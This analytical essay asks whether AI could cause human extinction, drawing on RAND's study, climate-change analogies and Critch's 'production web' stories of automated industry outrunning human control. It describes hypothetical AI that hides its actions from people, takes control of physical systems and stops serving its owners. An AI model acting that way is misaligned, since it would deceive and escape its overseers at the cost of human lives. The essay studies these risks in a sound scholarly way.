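In the RAND Corporation's *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (May 2025), Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon tried to refute the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. They examined nuclear war, engineered diseases and climate change. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Vermeer explains that they considered only whether an AI could succeed in killing everyone, not whether it would try.

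They concluded that nuclear weapons would probably leave survivors, even if an AI launched all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads. They considered engineered diseases a plausible threat, but an AI would still have to reach the communities that cut themselves off. They found that speeding up ordinary warming would not cause extinction, because people could move to new places, including the poles.

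The exception was a set of greenhouse gases much stronger than CO2, which last for hundreds or thousands of years. Vermeer writes that a few hundred megatonnes would heat the Earth until no part of it was habitable. The world makes more plastic than that each year. According to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), the study calls this "a true extinction threat" but adds that AI's part in causing it is unclear. The heating scenario therefore came closest to refuting the hypothesis.

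Vermeer insists that none of the extinction scenarios could happen by accident. He lists four things an AI would need:

- the objective of causing extinction;
- control of key physical systems, such as chemical plants;
- the ability to win people's help and hide its actions from them;
- the ability to keep operating after people were gone.

He does accept that someone might create an AI with all four, perhaps without intending to. He therefore uses "accident" to mean extinction that no AI or person seeks, which excludes extinction sought by an AI that someone created by mistake.

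Critics object that the study covers only three familiar threats and gives no reason why a more capable AI would limit itself to them. A researcher listing the options of something much smarter than any person will probably miss some. Defenders can answer that unknown methods are easy to imagine but impossible to test, so the critics should name one. Loss of farmland is a reasonable candidate, since ordinary technology could cause it and it isn't among the three.

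Another criticism is that an AI could take control of the world long before it could kill everyone. Conquerors rarely need to kill more than a small part of a population before the rest give in. Once in control, an AI could take as long as it liked to cause extinction, or let people die out through neglect. This weakens the study's argument about isolated survivors, who would be safe from a sudden attack but might not survive centuries under a hostile or indifferent ruler. The criticism doesn't show that an AI could take control.

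Others at RAND have been more worried about gradual harm. In RAND's *Is AI an Existential Risk?* (2024), Benjamin Boudreaux describes his main concern as small harms that get worse over time, and compares AI with climate change as a possible "slow-moving catastrophe". That concern falls largely outside the scope of a study of attempts to kill everyone.

### What counts as an accident?

An explosion at a chemical plant is an accident because nobody expects or wants it. The owners of a coal plant don't want to warm the planet either, but they know they are doing it. If AI-driven industry made the Earth uninhabitable as a known side effect, the deaths would be unintended but not accidental in the ordinary sense.

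As The Sociable reports it, RAND's main reason for ruling out unintended extinction by greenhouse gas is that production on that scale would have to be hidden from people, which implies intent. The argument holds if people would notice the gases, object and be able to stop their production. But power stations and vehicles release tens of billions of tonnes of CO2 a year in full view, and in the story by Critch and Tsimerman, people see what the machines are doing but can't prevent it. If nobody could stop an industry, its activity wouldn't need to be hidden, and two of Vermeer's four requirements, the objective and the deception, would no longer be necessary.

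His point about survivors is stronger. If the AIs running industry were merely indifferent to people, they would have no reason to hunt down a fishing village on a remote island, so starvation and local pollution would probably miss some groups. But the atmosphere carries heat and long-lived gases everywhere, so they could destroy every refuge without anyone looking for it.

Even so, strong greenhouse gases seem an unlikely cause of unintended extinction. An indifferent industry would need some reason to make hundreds of megatonnes of them and then let them escape, and neither Vermeer's article nor the quoted parts of the study gives one. If the gases were useful, the industry would lose material with every leak. If they were a by-product, it might be able to change the process or capture them easily. Waste heat is harder to avoid because all energy use produces it. But without a deliberate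 effort to heat the planet, waste heat would cause extinction only if energy use on Earth grew several hundredfold, mostly from sources other than sunlight.

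## Testing the analogy: what a precedent short of extinction can support

The stories about AI-driven industry depend on assumptions about energy, land and political power, most of which the climate record can't confirm. Climate change could still make the stories more believable if it is an earlier example of the same process. Whether it does depends on which features the two cases share and whether those features affect the risk of extinction.

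### When a similarity counts

Someone arguing by analogy takes two cases that are alike in some known ways and concludes that a further feature of one probably belongs to the other too. Philosophers call the better-known case the source and the other the target. Here the source is climate change and the target is an economy that depends heavily on AI.

Counting similarities is a poor way to judge such an argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) illustrates this by comparing swans with lines. "Has the same colour as" follows the same logical rules among swans as "has the same length as" does among lines. Swans of the same colour often gather in groups, but that is no reason to expect lines of the same length to do so.

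The philosopher Mary Hesse proposed a stricter test in 1966. The source case and the target case must share observable properties, and in the source those properties must be causally connected to the feature that the arguer wants to carry over to the target. The argument fails if the target is known to lack an essential property or cause of the source. For example, physicists once explained the flow of heat by comparing heat to a fluid, but on Hesse's view the comparison became unacceptable when they discovered that heat is not conserved.

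Her test is sometimes too strict. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin predicted that pointed metal rods would attract lightning. He based this on a dozen other similarities between lightning and the electricity in his laboratory. He knew of no cause connecting those similarities to the attraction, but he was right. Paul Bartha's later account requires a clear connection in the source, which need not be causal, and some reason to think that the same kind of connection could hold in the target. Under both accounts, a similarity counts only if it is relevant to the conclusion.

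A relevant similarity can even count against an analogy's conclusion. Microbes live in frozen Antarctic lakes, which suggests that simple life might exist on Mars. Mars is colder today than it was 3.5 billion years ago, which makes it more like Antarctica. But cold makes life harder, so ancient Mars was probably a better place for microbes.

The climate analogy meets these standards fairly well as an argument about mechanism. Companies run by AI could have the same incentive to pollute as companies run by people, so they could pollute for the same reason. The analogy doesn't show that the harm would be severe enough to cause extinction, because climate change is not a precedent for extinction.

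A critic who finds the climate case reassuring is also arguing by analogy. People are likely to survive climate change because of particular limits, such as the finite supply of fuel, so the critic has to show that an AI-driven economy would have those limits too. Each limit that the two economies share counts against extinction.

Differences between the cases can also be useful. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of studies that compare AI with nuclear technology, points out that we can learn from finding a reason why a successful nuclear policy would fail for AI. Similarly, if a limit protects people from climate change but would be missing from an AI-driven economy, governments might try to replace it.

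### How writers on AI use the precedent

The climate precedent is most clearly used to argue that an industry can become hard to control. Critch and Russell (2023) ask whether an entire industry could become a threat to the world in *TASRA*, a classification of the ways AI could harm whole societies. They observe that people built the fossil fuel industry and now find it very hard to shut down or even regulate, because oil companies interfere with regulators in many places. The tobacco industry was similar for many years. They suggest that an AI industry could behave the same way but much faster.

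The severity in this argument comes from a fictional "production web", not from fossil fuels. The web is a group of automated companies that trade with one another. Companies automate because rivals that are slower to do so fail. Once the companies can meet all their needs within the web, they have no commercial reason to keep people alive, and they use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen. Critch and Russell cite algal blooms as a real example of production with harmful side effects and no people involved. The blooms live on sunlight and seawater and sometimes poison animals.

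Critch (2024), in *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech*, compares people who would let machines take over the economy for a short-term goal with oil executives who do nothing about global warming. He gives a 50% chance that humanity will gradually hand control to AI and die out as a result, and an additional 35% chance of extinction from losing control of one of the first very capable systems. Both figures are personal forecasts. The comparison with oil executives makes the motive believable but doesn't support the 50% estimate.

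In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) compares the build-up of AI harms to greenhouse gas emissions, which are individually minor but dangerous in total. In her account, many small harms weaken institutions and markets until a modest shock sets off a collapse from which civilisation never recovers. That would be an existential catastrophe, but many people could survive it, so the climate comparison fits her conclusion better than it would fit a prediction of extinction.

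One possible objection, reconstructed here from the low published estimates, is that climate change is a poor precedent because it probably won't cause extinction. In Scientific American, Michael Vermeer describes his team's related hypothesis that people are "too adaptable, too plentiful and too dispersed" for AI to wipe out. But his study covered only deliberate attempts, and he doesn't discuss whether climate change is a good model for unintended harm.

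### Two separate probabilities

Suppose a forecaster gives a 0.5 chance that an AI-driven economy would badly damage the planet through uncoordinated activity, then raises it to 0.8 after studying climate change. To find the chance of extinction, she still has to multiply 0.8 by the chance that such damage would kill everyone.

| Chance that the damage kills everyone (invented) | Extinction risk before studying climate change | Extinction risk afterwards |
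|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005 | 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.008 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 | 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 |

The climate evidence multiplies either answer by 1.6. It could at most double the answer, because the chance of damage starts at 0.5 and can't exceed 1. Using 0.1 instead of 0.01 makes the answer ten times larger, and the forecaster can't choose between those numbers by looking at how hard it has been to cut emissions.

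Her rise from 0.5 to 0.8 is also generous. It takes the odds from 1 to 1 to 4 to 1, so she must think the climate record is four times as likely if uncoordinated damage is the rule as if it isn't. One case is weak support for that, especially if she picked it because it went badly. Governments dealt much better with the gases destroying the ozone layer, and agreed in 1987 to cut them. Few companies made those gases, and substitutes were available. Critch and Russell offer food safety as another success. Amounts of lead too small to notice in any one meal can slowly harm people's mental health, and regulators now prevent this by testing food and requiring shops to keep clear records.

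Climate evidence could even lower the forecaster's estimate of extinction risk. Suppose she also concludes that industries tend to meet limits before they destroy everything, and cuts the chance that the damage would kill everyone from 0.01 to 0.005. That estimate would then fall from 0.005 to 0.004, although she has become more confident that the damage will happen.

### Five limits in three kinds of economy

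The chance that damage kills everyone could be closer to 0.01 or to 0.1, depending on which limits would still apply. The table rates five limits from the climate case in three economies. In the first, people run the economy and use AI as a tool. In the second, AI systems run it but need people for some of the work. In the third, AI systems run it and need neither people nor living nature. The ratings are rough judgements, not published findings.

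| Limiting factor | Run by people using AI | Run by AI that needs people | Run by AI that needs neither people nor nature |
|---|---|---|---|
| A finite stock of fuel | Strong for fossil fuel, weak for fusion | Strong for fossil fuel, weak for fusion | Strong for fossil fuel, weak for fusion |
| Polluters need food and a livable climate | Strong | Moderate: protects the people it needs | Absent |
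| Damage shrinks the economy or provokes regulation | Moderate | Weak to moderate | Weak: machines would still need cooling |
| Change is slow enough to adapt to | Moderate, if growth stays near today's rate | Weak if growth is fast | Weak if growth is fast |
| People in refuges control resources | Strong | Moderate | Weak, unless AI systems or their owners protect people |

The fuel entries are the same in every column because that limit depends on the power source, not on who runs the economy. A human-run industry powered by fusion could in principle overheat the planet too. Burning the finite stock of fossil fuel could not cause one of the dangers in the production web story, the loss of atmospheric oxygen. Burning 3 trillion tonnes of carbon would consume about 8 trillion tonnes of oxygen, less than 1% of the roughly 1,200 trillion tonnes in the atmosphere. Machines would have to remove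 oxygen in some other way and on a vastly larger scale, so shortages of farmland and water are much more plausible.

The need for food restrains polluters mainly through the economy as a whole, which would shrink if warming killed most of its workers and customers. An oil company's own emissions barely affect what its managers eat, so their own need for food gives them little reason to stop. The same limit would apply to an economy run by AI systems that needed people, but it would protect only the people they needed. The owners of machines that depended on 10 million technicians would have good reason to keep those technicians fed and cool while everyone else starved, which would be a global catastrophe but not an extinction.

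This protection might also be temporary. Critch and Russell compare AI with colonies that at first depended on a home country and later became strong enough to revolt. Critch lists the industries that machines would need to maintain themselves, including mining, materials, construction, utilities, manufacturing and freight. Machines would still depend on people if only people could do even one essential task in these industries. But competing companies would have a strong incentive to automate that task so they no longer had to wait for human workers.

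### Regulation and speed

People who run an economy can usually regulate it, though often late. The *Expert Assessment* (2025) of AI's systemic environmental risks warns that companies could deploy advanced models faster than governments can develop effective environmental rules. It focuses on harms that spread through supply chains and infrastructure, beyond the energy and water that AI uses directly. Faster deployment would weaken both regulation and adaptation, because governments and farmers would have less time to respond to the same damage.

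Competition between countries could weaken regulation further. In one story in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021), some countries relax their rules to attract automated companies, and their economies boom. Stricter countries then relax their own rules or lose influence. Some people ask governments to shut the companies down, but that would mean a civil war against the companies and everyone who relies on them. By then people depend on machines, whether or not that dependence is still mutual. In *TASRA*, even the best ending to a similar story involves decades of economic disruption and perhaps famine.

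The story assumes that no group of large countries sets common rules. Climate policy makes that failure easy to imagine, but the ozone agreement shows that it isn't inevitable. If people still controlled AI, they might also use it to breed heat-tolerant crops, monitor pollution or build cooled housing much faster than they could today. Fast growth is therefore most dangerous when it increases the damage without increasing people's ability to protect themselves, as it might in an economy that no longer served them.

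### Would heat stop the machines?

Machines need cooling, so an overheated planet would affect them too. If heat made factories fail before it killed everyone, the damage would be self-limiting even in an economy that did not depend on people.

A rough calculation suggests that the limit would come too late to protect people. Many computer chips can run at about 85°C, and they lose heat to the air at a rate roughly proportional to the temperature difference. Air at 15°C is 70 degrees cooler than such a chip. With 20°C of warming, the difference would shrink to 50 degrees, and a data centre would need about 1.4 times as much cooling surface or airflow. At an average temperature of 57°C, typical of a moist greenhouse, it would need about 2.5 times as much. People could not survive outdoors in such a climate, but the main effect on data centres would be higher cooling costs. Other equipment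 may be more delicate than chips, and heatwaves would be hotter than the average, so the true cost would be higher than this calculation implies.

That expense could matter if the machines' owners acted together, since they might all prefer a cooler planet. But no company could cool the planet by cutting only its own waste heat, so the owners would face the same problem as today's polluters. AI systems might solve it if they were better than governments at making agreements and checking that others keep them. Even then, they would have no reason of their own to choose a temperature that suited people.

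### Would anyone protect people?

The most contested entry in the table is for refuges in the third economy. In a hotter world run by people, the inhabitants of a cool valley could own the land, store grain and defend themselves. If machines controlled the economy, people might keep the valley only until someone more powerful wanted it. But AI systems or their owners might choose to protect people they didn't need, as many governments protect gorillas and tigers.

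Protecting people from hunger could take fairly little land. Cropland covers about a tenth of the world's land, and a population large enough to avoid extinction would need only a tiny fraction of that cropland. A single owner could set aside a reserve without anyone else's agreement. Protecting people from heat is harder, because heat from every factory would reach the reserve. The owner would have to persuade the other owners to limit their energy use, or keep the inhabitants in cooled buildings and grow their food indoors. A rich enough economy could do this for a few thousand people, though their lives would depend completely on the owner.

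Critch doubts that everyone with power would want to prevent extinction. He expects 1 to 10% of humanity to tolerate an economy that gradually stops serving people, and thinks more than 1% of AI developers, perhaps as many as 10%, would accept human extinction for the sake of some other goal. The figure for developers comes from his own conversations with hundreds of colleagues, not a survey. In his view, the tolerant minority would gain power as machines took over more of the economy. Obedient AI would not prevent this, because it would obey owners who didn't care whether humanity survived.

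Some readers of these stories have objected that an AI faithfully serving a company's shareholders would be unlikely to let them starve. In Critch's stories, companies that stop to consult people fall behind, so the owners gradually lose track of what their companies are doing. This partly answers the objection, because it explains why companies might reinvest nearly everything they earn, but it doesn't explain why none of them would spend a tiny share of its wealth on keeping a few thousand people alive, which would barely affect its ability to compete.

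The strongest answer is that AI systems may not serve their owners faithfully, or that the owners may lose their property. In the story by Critch and Tsimerman, moral arguments for preserving people have little political force. Survival would then depend on what the machines valued. Climate change is not a precedent for that situation, because people who wanted to live made all the decisions that caused it.

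Another invented example combines the three economies. Suppose their chances, in the order of the table, are 60%, 30% and 10%, and the chances that serious damage would kill everyone are 0.1%, 1% and 20%. The overall chance that serious damage would kill everyone is then 0.0006 + 0.003 + 0.02, or about 2.4%. The third economy accounts for 85% of this, although it is the least likely. A forecaster with numbers like these should spend most of her effort on whether the third economy will exist and whether anyone in it would protect people.

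### Why nobody can point to a past human extinction

A defender of the precedent can reply that it is unfair to ask for an example that ended in human extinction, since nobody would be alive to cite it. This is the selection effect that Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom described for natural disasters. If a disaster has probability P, and observers survive it with probability Q, the share of surviving observers who find one in their past is:

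PQ / (1 − P + PQ)

Suppose 100 planets have industrial species. Half of the planets suffer severe habitat damage, and only a tenth of those keep any inhabitants. That leaves 55 inhabited planets, 50 undamaged and five damaged. Only five of the 55, or 9%, have such damage in their past, although the true rate was 50%. If nobody could survive the damage, no surviving historian would find any in their own planet's past.

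The fact that humans have not gone extinct is therefore very weak evidence that uncoordinated damage is safe. It would be weak evidence even without this effect, because industrial economies have existed for only about 250 years. A species that faced a 20% chance of extinction every century would still have a 57% chance of surviving that long.

The record for natural threats is much longer. ÓhÉigeartaigh reports that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues used the survival time of the genus *Homo* to estimate that threats such as asteroids and volcanoes have less than a 1 in 870,000 chance of causing extinction in any given year. Baum cautions that this estimate leaves out how such threats might interact with the weaknesses of modern civilisation. It also has no bearing on automated industry, which our ancestors never encountered.

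The reply removes one argument for safety without adding an argument for danger. It also applies only when no observers remain, and people can study the disappearance of a local population if others survive elsewhere. Polynesians lived on Pitcairn and Henderson islands for several centuries but were gone when Europeans arrived. Archaeologists suspect that they exhausted local resources and lost their trade with a larger island, whose inhabitants had damaged their own environment. If that is right, people can damage a habitat until nobody is left in it, at least on a small island that depends on imports.

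### Species that people have driven extinct

The extinction of other species is also observable, and is a closer precedent for severity. The 2019 global assessment by IPBES, the international body that reviews research on biodiversity, counted at least 680 vertebrate species that people have driven to extinction since 1500, about 1% of those described. IPBES also found that changes in land use have harmed nature on land more than any other cause since 1970. By comparison, ÓhÉigeartaigh notes that disease contributed to only 3.7% of known extinctions between 1500 and 2008.

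The Rocky Mountain locust is an example. In the 1870s its swarms probably contained trillions of insects and stripped farms across the American West. Within about 30 years the species was extinct. The leading explanation is that settlers ploughed and grazed the river valleys where it bred between outbreaks. The settlers hated the locusts, but they were trying to farm the valleys and didn't know they were destroying a species.

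The passenger pigeon also declined from billions of birds to none, and the last one died in a zoo in 1914. Commercial hunting was the main cause, along with forest clearing, so the pigeon is a weaker example of extinction as a side effect. Both cases show that large numbers alone are poor protection, which counts against the "too plentiful" part of Vermeer's hypothesis.

His other two points are stronger. The locust seems to have depended on a small area for breeding, and the pigeon may have needed huge flocks to breed successfully. Roughly 90% of the bird species lost since 1500 lived on islands, with nowhere else to go. People live on every continent, eat almost anything and can store food, build shelters and move before a danger arrives. They can also work out what is killing them, negotiate and fight back. But they breed more slowly than most animals, which makes them more vulnerable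 in one respect, because a small group would take a long time to recover its numbers.

Rats may be a better comparison than locusts. Rats are widespread and adaptable, and people have failed to get rid of them despite deliberately killing them for centuries. But rats eat what people grow and throw away. An economy of machines would produce no food scraps, so people might find it much harder to survive alongside it.

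The share of land that industry takes also matters. Ecologists often estimate that the number of species in a region varies with roughly the fourth root of its habitat area. By that rule, losing half of the habitat would eventually eliminate about 16% of species, losing 90% would eliminate 44%, and losing 99% would eliminate 68%. The rule can overestimate losses, partly because many species can also live on farms and in cities. Farming already occupies nearly half of the world's habitable land, so vertebrate losses may eventually exceed the 1% recorded so far even if people take no more land. Humans are widespread generalists, so they would probably be among the last species to die out.

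This precedent would apply only if AI systems controlled the land and had little need for the people living on it, as people do with wildlife. An economy run by people doesn't meet that condition, and one that still needs human workers meets it only in part. In an economy that needs neither people nor living nature, people would lose the advantages of owning land and making laws, but they would keep their wide range and varied diet. Those traits would help them survive the loss of farmland in most places, but would be little use if waste heat made the whole planet unlivable.
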